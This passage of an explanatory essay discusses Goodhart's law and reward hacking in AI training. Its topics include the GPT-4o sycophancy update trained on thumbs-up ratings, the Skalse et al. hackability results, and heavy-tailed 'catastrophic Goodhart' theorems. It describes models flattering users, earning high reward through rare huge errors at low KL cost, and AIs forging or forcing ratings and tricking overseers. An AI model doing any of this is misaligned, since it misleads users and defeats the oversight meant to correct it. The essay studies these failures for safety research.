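Wentworth also recalls, with less certainty, that a long commute makes people much unhappier than they expect, while a crippling injury or the death of a loved one usually affects their long-term happiness less than they expect. Better information could correct some of these mistakes, so they belong mostly to $S-F$. But part of a person may be happy about something while another part is unhappy, and people sometimes want to want things they don't. These conflicts are harder to fix, because knowing more facts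 wouldn't necessarily help the person decide which part to listen to.

He expects these differences to matter even when ratings are only mildly optimised. He suggests that the modern economy already shows the effect, since it has made most people visibly well off but often leaves them not very happy from moment to moment.

Raters can also create an $R-S$ gap themselves, without any interference, by giving ratings that differ from what they think. One commenter on the dialogue gave social desirability bias (the tendency to give answers that sound good) as an example of the predictable errors in Yudkowsky's point 20. The commenter expects most people to say, if asked, that there is no limit to what people should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. Hardly anyone acts on that answer, and an AI that did would take the money from every other patient.

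In April 2025, OpenAI encountered a gap between what users approve of and what benefits them. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

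The button and the database worked, and the users could read every word they were rating. But a user who enjoys one flattering answer may not want an assistant that agrees with everything. Before the full release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned much worse behaviour from a similar signal.

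### Goodhart's law and small errors

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

Wentworth claims that the law is about generalisation, not approximation. He worries about proxies that are accurate in familiar situations but far off in others, not proxies that are slightly off everywhere.

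There is a short proof that being slightly off everywhere does little harm. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ and $U(x)$ its score on the proxy. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $x_U$ be the option with the highest score and $x_V$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V(x_U)\;\ge\;U(x_U)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(x_V)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(x_V)-2\varepsilon$$

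The outer steps hold because the proxy is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and the middle step holds because $x_U$ has the highest score. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$, no matter how many options there are or how thoroughly the optimiser searches them. If a rater scores flats out of 100 and is never off by more than two points, a robot that maximises the score ends up with a flat within four points of the best possible.

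Suppose instead that a proxy is exactly right about 999 options, the best of which is worth 100 points. The thousandth option is worth −1,000, but the proxy scores it +1,000. The proxy's average error is two points, no larger than the other rater's could be. But an optimiser that searches all thousand options will choose the last one and end up 1,100 points worse off than with the best option.

A less thorough search would probably be fine, because an optimiser that compares ten random options has only a 1% chance of finding the bad one. Testing doesn't help much, because a check of 100 random options misses the bad one nine times out of ten. If the bad option only becomes available after training, as the suits for the actual raters do, the proxy can have a perfect record until then.

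Wentworth adds that a proxy can safely be more wrong about bad options if it also scores them as bad. This is because the proof relies on the proxy's accuracy for only two options, the one the optimiser picks and the one that is really best. If the proxy scored the disastrous option at −3,000, or even +50, the optimiser would still choose the option worth 100.

Tyre thought the requirement might be too strict in another way, because some situations are so unlikely that a mistake about them doesn't matter. But he accepted that nobody can say in advance which situations a far more capable AI will create, so in practice the proxy has to be roughly right everywhere.

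### Counting pages

Tyre wasn't convinced at first that approximation was harmless. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, so he switched to lighter books he could read faster. He got little of what he cared about because the page count captured his goal badly. He wouldn't have said that the measure had failed to generalise to a new domain of easy books.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Tyre's old books gave him 20 pages and 10 units of value per hour, while a light novel gives him 60 pages and 4 units. At the old books' rate of half a unit per page, an hour with the light novel should be worth 30 units, but it is worth only 4. The page count is exact for one kind of book and wrong by 26 units for the other, so the bound guarantees very little. In this sense the example fits Wentworth's claim, because pages tracked value in the books Tyre used to choose but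 stopped doing so in the books he chose once he was counting.

But Tyre is right that "generalisation" is a misleading word for it. Light novels aren't exotic, and he could have predicted the problem before reading any. A proxy needs to be accurate for every option the optimiser might pick, and it can fall short even when all the options are ordinary books. Tyre accepted that the dangerous kind of failure is a proxy that "veers wildly" from the truth in some region. His page count was a mild case, and he could stop using it.

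### Leaving out a room

Skalse and colleagues ask a stricter question, whether a higher score on the proxy can *ever* go with a lower true value. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can make things worse.

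They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below are the values of the three rooms, in that order:

| True values | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Each extra point on the proxy is worth at least as much as a clean kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
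| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3) |

The designers can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. They can ignore the differences between rooms until one room becomes worth more than the other two combined. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in.

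Even the safe examples are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the robot in the first row can also act at random, one possible policy is to clean the attic 10% of the time and do nothing else, which scores 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another is to always clean the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

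Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens under very general conditions. If a robot can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two treats every policy as equally good. With a finite set of policies, a less trivial unhackable pair of reward functions always exists.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because "hackable" doesn't measure how much anyone stands to lose. A robot that fully maximises the proxy in the first row will clean the attic and the bedroom, and at worst leave its owner with a dirty kitchen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave the question of when a hackable proxy is safe enough to later work.

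They also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that is closer to the snapshot case. If a proxy leaves out some of the things people value, optimising it can make the true value arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further improvement in one thing brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others. An AI that arranges scenes for a camera faces a similar trade-off. Once the pictures are nearly perfect, a slight further improvement may require a lot of material, and the AI will take it from places no picture shows.

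### When choosing the highest score still works

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on the dialogue that choosing very high scores on a flawed proxy doesn't always end badly. He and Drake Thomas had proved theorems about this. Drake Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, sets out the model. The proxy is the true value plus an error,

$$U=V+X,$$

and optimisation means choosing at random among the options whose score is at least some threshold $t$. In the notation for ratings, $V$ is $G$ and $X$ is the total error $R-G$. The theorems describe what happens to the average of $V$ as $t$ rises without limit, if $V$ and $X$ are independent.

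The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors become rare so quickly that fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations also exceed five. Extreme values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, then 64% of the errors above four are also above five.

Suppose half of all plans are good, with a value of 1, and the other half are worth 0. The table shows what share of the plans that reach each score are good:

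| Required score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 61.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55.2% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50.5% |

If errors are normally distributed, raising the threshold keeps improving the result, because a good plan needs a smaller error to reach the threshold and smaller errors are much more common. If errors are heavy-tailed, selection helps at first, but nearly every plan that scores 100 does so because of one enormous error, which a good plan is hardly more likely to have than a bad one.

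The general results follow the same pattern. If the error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as a normal or bounded error does, stronger selection raises the average $V$ towards its upper limit, or indefinitely if it has no limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, the average $V$ ends up no higher than it would be without selection, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls "catastrophic Goodhart". If $V$ has a heavy tail and the error's tail is sufficiently lighter, selection favours high $V$ instead.

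Kwa's objection therefore shows that accuracy everywhere is sufficient but not necessary. A normally distributed error has no maximum, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound does not apply. Yet if value and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score adds half a point of value on average, however high the score.

A later paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), applies these ideas to the penalty that developers use to keep a trained model close to its starting model. It shows that relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value if the error is light-tailed and independent of that value. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before.

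The heavy-tailed distribution from the table shows how a model could do this. In that distribution, an error of 100 million or more occurs once in $10^{16}$ answers. A model that produced one such answer in every 10,000 would raise its average reward by at least 10,000 points. The other 9,999 answers could stay as they were, so the model's KL divergence from the original, the usual measure of distance between models, would be only about 0.003. That is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 54% of the time, so the penalty would be very small.

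### When the error depends on the value

Another commenter objected to describing a proxy as the true value plus an error. Anyone can take two unrelated functions, call one the proxy and the other the value, and call the difference between them the error. That error is generally not independent of the value, because it is calculated from the value. The commenter thinks this describes a badly misspecified proxy, which matches the value in training more or less by coincidence and is unrelated to it elsewhere.

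Kwa agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably the biggest weakness of the work. But he defended the split itself, arguing that the error has a natural meaning if, for example, the proxy rewards ways of tricking the overseer that add nothing of value. He also doubted that the match in training would be a coincidence, since developers train the proxy on features that correlate with value.

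When a rater's errors aren't independent of the plans' values, reducing those errors can make choosing the top-scoring plan much less useful. Suppose that value has a standard deviation of 1 and the rater's error a standard deviation of 2, both normal and independent. Plans that score 50 then have an average value of 10. Now suppose the rater becomes perfect at judging unusually good and bad plans but keeps making the same errors about ordinary ones, with values between −1 and 1. A plan that scores 50 is now almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error, and so worth at most 1, because plans that are really worth 50 are much rarer.

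A reader's review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a more vivid reason to doubt independence. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than actual people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal by reading it, but not if the proposal is superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such effects to behave like random noise.

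Wentworth's three cases don't fit the independent model either. If value and error are independent, choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a more valuable plan always has at least as good a chance of reaching the threshold. But the AI that puts its raters in suits does far worse than a random plan would. The suits cause both the harm and the false rating, so value and error are not independent.

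A rating scale with a maximum makes the dependence exact. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a single rating can't overstate the value of a good outcome by much. It can overstate the value of a terrible outcome by any amount, because harm has no such limit. Every plan that secures a thumbs-up has an error of exactly

$$X=1-V,$$

so the worse the plan, the larger the error. Once an AI can force or forge the rating, all the plans that do so get the same score, and nothing in the score favours the least harmful of them.
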